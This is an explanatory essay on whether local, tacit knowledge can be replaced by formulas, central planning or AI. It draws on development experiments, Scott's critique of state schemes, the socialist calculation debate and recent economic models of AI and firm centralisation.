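Neighbours knew things about business owners that basic records would have missed. According to J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, owners who looked most promising on facts such as age, education and household size gained 13.6 per cent a month. Those who looked most promising when the researchers combined these facts with the neighbours' reports gained 38 per cent. This result favours adding local knowledge to a formula rather than replacing the formula with it.

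Some groups learned beforehand that their rankings would affect who got a grant. Their reports were about a third less accurate, because people favoured relatives and friends. The researchers also paid some owners for accuracy, with an honest answer earning about two-thirds of a day's wage on average. These payments more than doubled the accuracy of the reports, even with grants at stake. Letting neighbours see one another's answers did little good once grants depended on them. J-PAL estimates that collecting such reports and paying for honesty costs about 70 cents a loan.

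So the neighbours' knowledge was real, but a lender could use it only through an explicit rule that somebody had designed. Hayek's followers can fairly say that the rule would have been useless without that knowledge.

### Standard methods in Indian textile plants

Another Indian experiment gave much clearer support to written procedure. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied 17 textile firms near Mumbai whose owners had run them for years. Consultants spent a month assessing plants in every firm. In 11 randomly chosen firms, they stayed another four months to introduce 38 standard practices, such as recording each day's defects, noting why machines stopped and labelling yarn stock.

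Productivity in those plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year compared with the others. Many owners hadn't known about the practices or hadn't believed they would be profitable. They knew their own looms and workers well, but nobody had counted the defects, so nobody could tell which loom or design caused most of them. The records gave the plants knowledge that no one there had, even tacitly. These firms had also survived for years without such records, which is hard to reconcile with the view that competition weeds out bad methods.

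The experiment was small, and the consultants worked alongside the managers for months, as a master would with an apprentice, rather than just handing over a manual. When Bloom and colleagues returned about eight years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, often after a manager left. They were still well ahead of the plants that had received only the assessment.

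### Scott on forests and villages

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James Scott examines schemes that people can't abandon as easily as a factory owner can abandon a bad procedure. He argues that governments simplify what they govern so that officials can count and tax it, and that they do great harm when they mistake the simplified picture for the whole.

His opening example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed old woodland with rows of a single species, usually Norway spruce, all of the same age. They could then calculate the yield from tables, and unskilled crews could do the work. The first crop grew very well. The second was often much poorer, apparently because the first had depended on soil built up by the old forest. A crop took about 80 years, so the foresters who made the tables had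 died by then. The tables counted only timber, but villagers had noticed much sooner that they were losing grazing, firewood and medicinal plants.

Scott also discusses Tanzania, where President Julius Nyerere's government moved at least five million people into planned villages between 1973 and 1976. Nyerere wanted them to farm together and live near schools, clinics and clean water. Officials often chose sites beside main roads, where they could reach people easily, even if the soil was poor or the fields were a long walk away. Some burned the old houses so that families couldn't go back. Farmers had known which of their plots held water in a dry year, but that knowledge was of little use elsewhere. Food production fell and the country had to import grain, though drought also hurt the harvests. The resettlement did bring schools and clinics closer to many families.

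Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for the knowledge that such schemes ignore, meaning practical skill that people acquire by dealing with changing local conditions. One of his examples is the advice that Squanto, a Native American, supposedly gave settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac might say to plant after a certain day in May, which would be right in one valley and wrong in the next, whereas oak leaves respond to the local spring. But Squanto's rule fits in one sentence and works for anyone with an oak tree. It is local knowledge but hardly tacit, and a government department could have printed it. Other examples of metis, such as a harbour pilot's feel for the currents, would be much harder to write down. Scott's evidence against ignoring local knowledge is therefore stronger than his evidence that officials could never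 have collected it.

### What about the schemes that worked?

Scott studies how "certain schemes" have failed, as his subtitle puts it. His cases can teach us a good deal about failure, but they can't show how often schemes fail or whether the successful ones had the same features. He partly guards against this by limiting his claim. He says that the worst disasters also needed rulers with unbounded faith in planning, the power to force it on people, and a society too weak to resist. He even credits the US Centers for Disease Control, whose network of reporting hospitals helped doctors recognise new illnesses such as Legionnaires' disease.

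Other scholars think the whole literature on government is skewed. In *Great Policy Successes* (2019), Mallory Compton and Paul 't Hart collected cases of public programmes that worked, because they thought researchers paid far more attention to failure. The anthropologist Fernando Coronil complained in a review of Scott's book that Scott said too little about the harm markets do when they simplify the world. Timber companies, as well as governments, have planted single-species forests.

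The eradication of smallpox is perhaps the clearest success of explicit design. When the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against the disease in 1967, it was infecting at least ten million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The campaign used a standard freeze-dried vaccine and a cheap forked needle that a new worker could learn to use within minutes. It also overrode some inherited practices, such as that of traditional inoculators in Afghanistan, who deliberately infected people with material from smallpox sores. This usually protected the patient but could start an outbreak.

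The smallpox eradication campaign originally planned to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population. In late 1966 William Foege, a doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine for that, so he asked missionaries to report cases by radio and vaccinated the people around each one. The outbreak ended although most of the region's population remained unvaccinated, and the campaign adopted his method elsewhere. In India, workers went from house to house with a photograph of a child with smallpox, and the campaign paid rewards for reports that led workers to new cases. The campaign's central staff supplied the science, but they couldn't know where the disease was until someone in the village told them. Some villagers had reason not to, because vaccination teams in South Asia sometimes used force.

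The same organisation had much less success with malaria. In 1955 it set out to eradicate the disease, mainly by spraying houses with DDT, and it gave up that aim in 1969. The campaign freed several countries from malaria, but in many others mosquitoes became resistant to the spray. People can also carry malaria without obvious symptoms, whereas a smallpox rash was easy for any neighbour to recognise. Both campaigns were ambitious and centrally designed, so those features can't explain why only one achieved its aim.

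### What decides the outcome

The speed of feedback explains much of the difference between the smallpox and forestry cases. A smallpox team knew within weeks whether it had contained an outbreak, while a forester had to wait 80 years for results. Slow feedback is a reason to distrust anyone's confidence, including a planner's, but it doesn't favour custom over a formula, because it hurts local judgement too.

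Formulas depend on the future resembling the past. Recht points out that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they become unreliable within a few years. Technology companies avoid this by constantly updating their formulas. An experienced person may notice a change sooner, as a doctor would notice the broken leg, but may also keep applying lessons that no longer hold. A rule can cope with change if it is tied to a sign that changes with the conditions, as the oak-leaf rule is.

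A formula also needs a measurable goal. If that goal leaves out part of what people want, a more accurate formula may serve them worse. The German foresters met their timber target very well for a century. In Indonesia, a better estimate of consumption would have moved payments further from what residents meant by poverty.

Dishonest reporting can distort both formulas and local judgement. Families can hide a motorbike from a surveyor, and neighbours favour their friends. Alatas and colleagues cite evidence that people in Colombia learned to manipulate a scoring system of this kind, and they think villagers might learn to manipulate the ranking meetings too. The Indian payments show that a small reward for accuracy can help, but researchers there could later check the answers against real profits.

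How easily a decision can be reversed affects how much accuracy people should demand before they act, though it doesn't make either formulas or local judgement more accurate. A government that pays the wrong households can correct its list next year. Officials should have better evidence than a promising plan before they burn down a family's house, because that loss is much harder to reverse.

Meehl's remedy, keeping count of an expert's exceptions, also requires many similar decisions. A parole board might collect ten exceptions in a month, but the village's herder would need 20 years if he overruled the measured height of the grass every other spring. Even then, the count would be weak evidence of the herder's judgement. A herder whose exceptions are right 70 per cent of the time has about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least seven of the ten right, and one who tossed a coin would have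 a 17 per cent chance.

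## Whether computers and AI could collect dispersed knowledge

A village can decide when to open its common by measuring the grass once each spring, but a government that ran a whole economy by formula would need to know about every mine, workshop and household. Economists have argued for a century about whether any government could. People on both sides often fail to distinguish four problems: working out a plan, getting the facts it requires, giving people a reason to report those facts truthfully, and discovering what nobody yet knows.

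### Mises and the missing prices

Ludwig von Mises, an older Austrian colleague of Hayek's, started the socialist calculation debate. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) granted that people in a socialist state could still trade consumer goods. Smokers might swap one cigar for five cigarettes, and planners could learn from that rate what people liked. But if the state owned all the machines and mines and never sold any, they would have no prices.

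Mises thought planners could easily decide that they wanted 1,000 hectolitres of wine rather than 500 of oil, but would struggle to find the cheapest way to make it. A planner choosing between a hydroelectric dam and a bigger coal mine has to compare different amounts of concrete, machinery and skilled labour over many years. Without prices, the planner has no common unit for adding them up. Mises said a household can manage without such a unit because one person can watch the whole process.

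The Italian economist Enrico Barone had already shown in 1908 that planners could in principle calculate the missing prices by solving a set of equations, if they knew everyone's preferences and every method of production. In the 1930s Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins replied that nobody could solve so many equations in practice.

### Prices by trial and error

The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought planners could run an economy without collecting dispersed knowledge. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, Lange (1936) proposed that a planning board announce a price for each material and machine. Managers would treat these prices as fixed, choose the cheapest way to produce, and ask for what they needed. The board would then raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything left over.

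This would work for the tin in the earlier example. With only 62 units available, the board would raise the price from 10 to 13, as the sellers did, without seeing either user's demand formula. So the state could have a usable price for tin even though it owned all the tin.

Abba Lerner, another socialist economist, supported Lange's plan but objected to its rules. In Lange's first version, managers were to produce at the lowest average cost, and each industry was to grow or shrink until its price equalled that cost. Lerner (1936), in *A Note on Socialist Economics*, objected that Lange had copied the description of a perfectly competitive market without asking which of its features made it beneficial. Suppose a railway has spare carriages, so that one more passenger costs it 2, while the average cost per passenger is 10. Under Lange's rule, someone who would pay 6 stays at home and the seat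 stays empty. Lerner wanted managers to produce anything that buyers valued at more than its marginal cost, meaning the cost of the extra unit, even if the enterprise lost money overall. Lerner's rule would fill the empty seat, but even a well-run railway might then make a loss, so a loss would no longer be a clear sign of bad management.

Hayek's *Socialist Calculation* (1940) treats the debate as closed on two ideas, planning without any values and having planners calculate the values themselves. That left trial and error, which he thought would be too slow because conditions would change again before the planning board caught up. He also pointed out that ships, buildings and large machines are often made to order, so the board would have no standard article to price.

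Another problem arises while the price is still wrong. If the board has set tin at 10, requests exceed supply by 18 units. In a market the tin goes to whoever offers more, but under Lange's rules nobody may offer more, and he doesn't make clear who should go without. If the firm that makes cans goes without, the canneries may have to stop as well.

### A plan in seventeen minutes

In an essay published in 1967, Lange recalled the objection that there were too many equations to solve and asked, "so what's the trouble?" He wrote that a computer could now solve them "in less than a second". He compared the market to an old-fashioned computer, slow and prone to booms and slumps.

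Lange wanted to keep markets for consumer goods. He accepted that some problems would be too large for any computer, and that forecasts of consumer purchases had to be checked against actual purchases. He thought computers would be most useful for planning long-term investment, because current prices reflect current conditions, which a large investment changes.

His new proposal gave up the best feature of the old one, which was that a board could post a price and watch what people asked for. To solve the equations beforehand, a computer needs the demand formulas themselves, and someone has to get them from the users of tin.

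The economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott tried to avoid this difficulty. In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993), they agree with Mises that planners can't know in advance what consumers would buy at every possible price. They propose that planners calculate something simpler, the total labour that goes into each product, including the labour in its materials.

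Suppose a tonne of steel takes 4 hours of direct labour and 2 tonnes of coal, while a tonne of coal takes 3 hours of direct labour and a tenth of a tonne of steel. The total labour needed for each depends on the total for the other. A computer can start with the direct labour alone, 4 and 3 hours, and use those numbers to recalculate the totals, which gives 10 hours for steel and 3.4 for coal. Repeating this step brings the totals closer to the exact answers, 12.5 and 4.25. Planners can use the same mathematics to work out how much steel and coal they need in total to produce a given list of final goods.

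Critics had assumed such a calculation was hopeless for an economy as large as the Soviet Union's, which had about 10 million products. Cottrell and Cockshott estimated how long it would take on a mid-1980s supercomputer.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Solve the equations exactly | 1.5 million years |
| Start with a guess and improve it 20 times | 3 years |
| Do the same, but skip inputs that a product doesn't use | 17 minutes |

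The last method is so much faster because most products use very few other products as direct inputs. Cottrell and Cockshott allow about 100 inputs per product. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko had joked that, with the help of computers, a complete plan for the following year would be ready in 30,000 years.

Under Cottrell and Cockshott's proposal, consumers would pay for goods with certificates for the hours they had worked. If a coat contains 10 hours of labour but the shops can sell the whole stock at 13 hours each, planners should order more coats. If the shops have to cut the price to 7 to sell them all, planners should order fewer. The proposal therefore keeps a market in consumer goods and relies on it for the information that Lange's computer lacked.

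Their estimate refutes the claim that a balanced plan takes too long to compute, and computers have become far faster since. But it covers only part of economic policy, because it assumes a single production method for each product, while a planner also has to choose between methods. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* accounts for limited stocks of equipment, but it also starts from a list of required outputs and doesn't address how planners should decide what goes on it.

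### Getting the facts, and getting the truth

The 17 minutes also exclude the time spent gathering the data. Cottrell and Cockshott suggest that each enterprise keep a spreadsheet of what it uses and makes, linked to the planners by a national network. The Soviet Union never came close to this. Its first input-output table, for 1960, distinguished only 157 products. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network in 1962, but the authorities refused to pay for it.

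Companies have since built such networks for themselves. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes how Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987. By 1991 a computer system was writing each shop's replacement orders, and central managers decided what to stock. Hayek's examples of local knowledge included surplus stock and half-empty ships. Such facts are dispersed but not tacit, and computers now collect many of them.

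Some Marxist writers have cited Walmart as proof that planning works. Mises had an answer to this in 1920, when he called the state-owned firms of his day a "socialistic oasis" in a market society. They could keep meaningful accounts because they bought and sold at prices formed in the market around them. Walmart also buys at market prices and competes for customers. Its success is good evidence that one organisation can keep track of an enormous stock, but it isn't evidence of how well Walmart would plan if there were no other firms.

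People may also lie, and a faster computer would not correct the resulting error. Suppose an official with a perfect computer asks the two users of tin for their demand formulas so that he can divide the 62 units. User A's true formula is 60 − 2P, but A reports 80 − 2P. The reported demands add up to 62 at a price of about 16.3, so the computer gives A 47 units instead of the 34 A would get by telling the truth. A's last unit is worth only about 6 to A, while B would value another at about 16.

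If A had to pay 16.3 per unit out of its own money, exaggerating would cost it more than it gained. But managers who spend the state's money, and expect the state to cover their losses, have much less to fear from a high price. Cottrell and Cockshott recognise this problem and want planners to close enterprises that waste labour. For major investments they would rely partly on experts, who would gain prestige for good judgment and lose influence for bad. They don't think such decisions require the prospect of a fortune. But rewarding experts with prestige doesn't give a factory manager a reason to report truthfully.

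Computers can help planners catch lies that leave a trace, for example by comparing a factory's reported output with its electricity use. It is harder to find out what the factory could have produced if its manager had tried. A 1990 introduction to Mises's essay describes Hayek's worry that Lange would need an army of controllers to compare each manager's methods with ones the manager never used. People also change their behaviour when they know how planners will use the data. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* gives examples of consumers who hoard and businesses that stop investing because they expect the state to take what they have.

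### Copying skilled workers

Even an honest expert can't report knowledge she can't put into words. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal quoted the AI company Thinking Machines, which cited Hayek and said that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and privately held. DBx (2026) reprinted the passage on the blog Cafe Hayek and added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. But unlike an abacus, AI systems can learn a skilled worker's habits from examples without anyone stating them, which weakens one of the oldest arguments against planning.

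The best-known evidence comes from "Generative AI at Work" (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company who answered technical questions by text chat. The company gave some of them, at different times, an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant had learned from earlier conversations which kinds of reply tended to work, including those the best agents used.

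Agents with the assistant solved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Among less skilled and less experienced agents, the gain was about 30 per cent. The most skilled and experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Novices also began to write more like the best agents, and they kept some of their improvement when the system was down. This suggests that they were learning good practice from the assistant, not just saving time on typing.

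The work suited the system well because everything the agent and the customer exchanged was text, and the company had records of whether each problem had been solved. The Cosmos Institute gives a harder case, in which a bank manager is talking to a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings. A transcript would omit most of this. Cameras and microphones could capture more, but she also decides what to ask next, and his answers depend on how much he trusts her.

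The Cosmos Institute doubts that more data could close this gap, since someone always has to decide what to record. That is a good reason to expect the data to be incomplete, though human experts miss things too. The institute concedes that Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory couldn't replace, and that cars now drive themselves. A machine doesn't need a driver's understanding if it can learn to drive well some other way.

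If skilled agents start to accept the machine's suggestions, the company may also run short of new examples of skilled work for the machine to learn from. Vermeule found a similar problem with precedent, since judges who defer to earlier judges add no information that later judges can use.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and Zoë Hitzig, an economist at Harvard and OpenAI, use a mathematical model to ask who should own a business once its local knowledge can move. In the model, two managers each run a café, and a headquarters works with both. All three decide how much effort to invest, for example in learning what the neighbours like to eat. They can't specify this effort in a contract, because nobody can foresee everything it will involve, so they bargain over the proceeds afterwards. A manager who owns her café gets a better deal because she could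 run it alone.

Suppose only the manager can use her knowledge of the neighbourhood, and the café is worthless without it. If headquarters takes ownership, she loses the chance to run the café alone and so has less reason to learn about the neighbourhood. Headquarters still needs her, so it has no more reason to invest than before. Local ownership is therefore better, as Hayek would have expected.

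If software can record what the manager knows, headquarters can own that knowledge together with the café. The choice then depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the value of her effort that the manager could achieve without headquarters, so if α is 0.2, extra effort is worth a fifth as much when she works alone.

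Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds using a standard method called the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it would add on arrival if the three arrived in random order. A manager arrives before headquarters half the time, and can then add only what she could produce alone. One time in six she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third of cases she arrives last, and it makes no difference who owns the cafés.

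If a little more effort is worth *v* when she works with headquarters and one café, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is

- λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if each manager owns her own

Central ownership gives her more reason to invest than local ownership does when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. At a λ of 1.7, she gets about 0.283*v* under central ownership and 0.267*v* under local ownership. At a λ of 1.5, she gets 0.25*v* under central ownership, which is less than under local ownership.

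This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Headquarters always invests at least as much when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can still be better at 1.5 if its investment matters enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also allow for a headquarters that can keep track of only some of its cafés. For *N* similar cafés, of which it can handle *K*, central ownership is better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

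With 21 cafés and an α of 0.2, the threshold is 3.66 if headquarters can handle seven of them, but 1.22 if it can handle all 21. AI could therefore favour central ownership both by making knowledge easier to transfer and by helping headquarters use it.

The model concerns firms, not national economies. The three parties choose the owner together, and they can measure what the cafés earn because outside customers and suppliers trade with them at market prices. A state that owned all the cafés, bakeries and farms would face Mises's problem again. The model also leaves out the possibility that headquarters misreads the knowledge it has bought.

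Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early signs of all three. In the 1980s, for example, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of US retail sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Most of this happened before the current kind of AI existed, and cheap imports or company takeovers could explain some of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig grant that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI, and suggest testing whether firms that adopt AI later centralise their decisions.

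### Knowledge can travel outwards too

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise firms but thinks it might do the opposite. He points out that the headquarters of a café chain has tacit knowledge of its own, about marketing and suppliers, while the franchise manual already spells out much of what the local manager does. If AI made an independent café owner as good as the chain at forecasting demand and managing stock, she might not need the chain.

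Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit that their reasoning can lead in this direction, but they expect central ownership to prevail where coordination matters greatly and managers can do little alone. Goldfarb objects partly because managers may soon be able to do more alone. If AI raised α from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for λ would rise from 1.6 to 2.8.

The customer support study fits both views. Good practice moved from skilled agents to novices, who then handled their own customers better, which is the kind of spread Goldfarb has in mind. But because the company controlled the assistant, it could keep using what the assistant had learned from the best agents after they left.

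Goldfarb's prediction depends on many people having access to powerful AI, and he thinks competition between several developers would help. The economist Daron Acemoglu was more worried in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate. Google and Microsoft were leading the development of AI, and he feared that much of humanity might end up getting its information from the same model. He argued that governments might now need regulation to keep decisions decentralised, although Hayek's followers usually oppose regulation because it interferes with decentralised decisions.

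Acemoglu also warned against treating planning as only an information problem. About five million Ukrainians died of famine in the early 1930s, and in his view Stalin knew enough to prevent it. Stalin used what he knew to take as much grain as possible. Better computers would have made that easier. Acemoglu's example is a strong argument against giving one authority so much power, however good its data are, but it applies to private monopolies only to the extent that people can't leave them.

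### Finding out by trying

Economists of the Austrian school, who follow Mises and Hayek, think even complete and truthful data would leave out the most important knowledge, because people create it by trading. The Cosmos Institute's main example is the Walkman, a portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a player that couldn't record, but Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, went ahead anyway, and people discovered they liked walking around with music.

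The institute concludes that Sony could not have arrived at the Walkman by collecting more information about what customers said they wanted. That may be true of surveys, but Morita had also noticed people taking large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars. Those observations are data too, and a machine might detect the same behavior. In another example, which the institute borrows from the economist Israel Kirzner, a mother pays five dollars for a toy to calm her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a plastic container. She had both at home but had never thought of combining them. A program that searched combinations of household objects might have found the toy before she did.

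Neither Morita nor a program could learn whether people would buy the Walkman without putting it on sale. AI may suggest more products and make better guesses about them, which would prevent some failures, but somebody still has to pay for a trial. The Austrian argument is therefore much stronger when applied to testing ideas than to coming up with them.

Planners can run trials too. Cottrell and Cockshott propose an innovation budget, a fixed share of society's labour for people with new ideas. They would divide it between two or more agencies so that someone refused by one could apply to another. Markets offer many more possible funders, and investors who bet wrong lose their own money. Morita could overrule the doubters at Sony and didn't have to persuade anybody outside it, whereas national agencies might well have asked to see the surveys.
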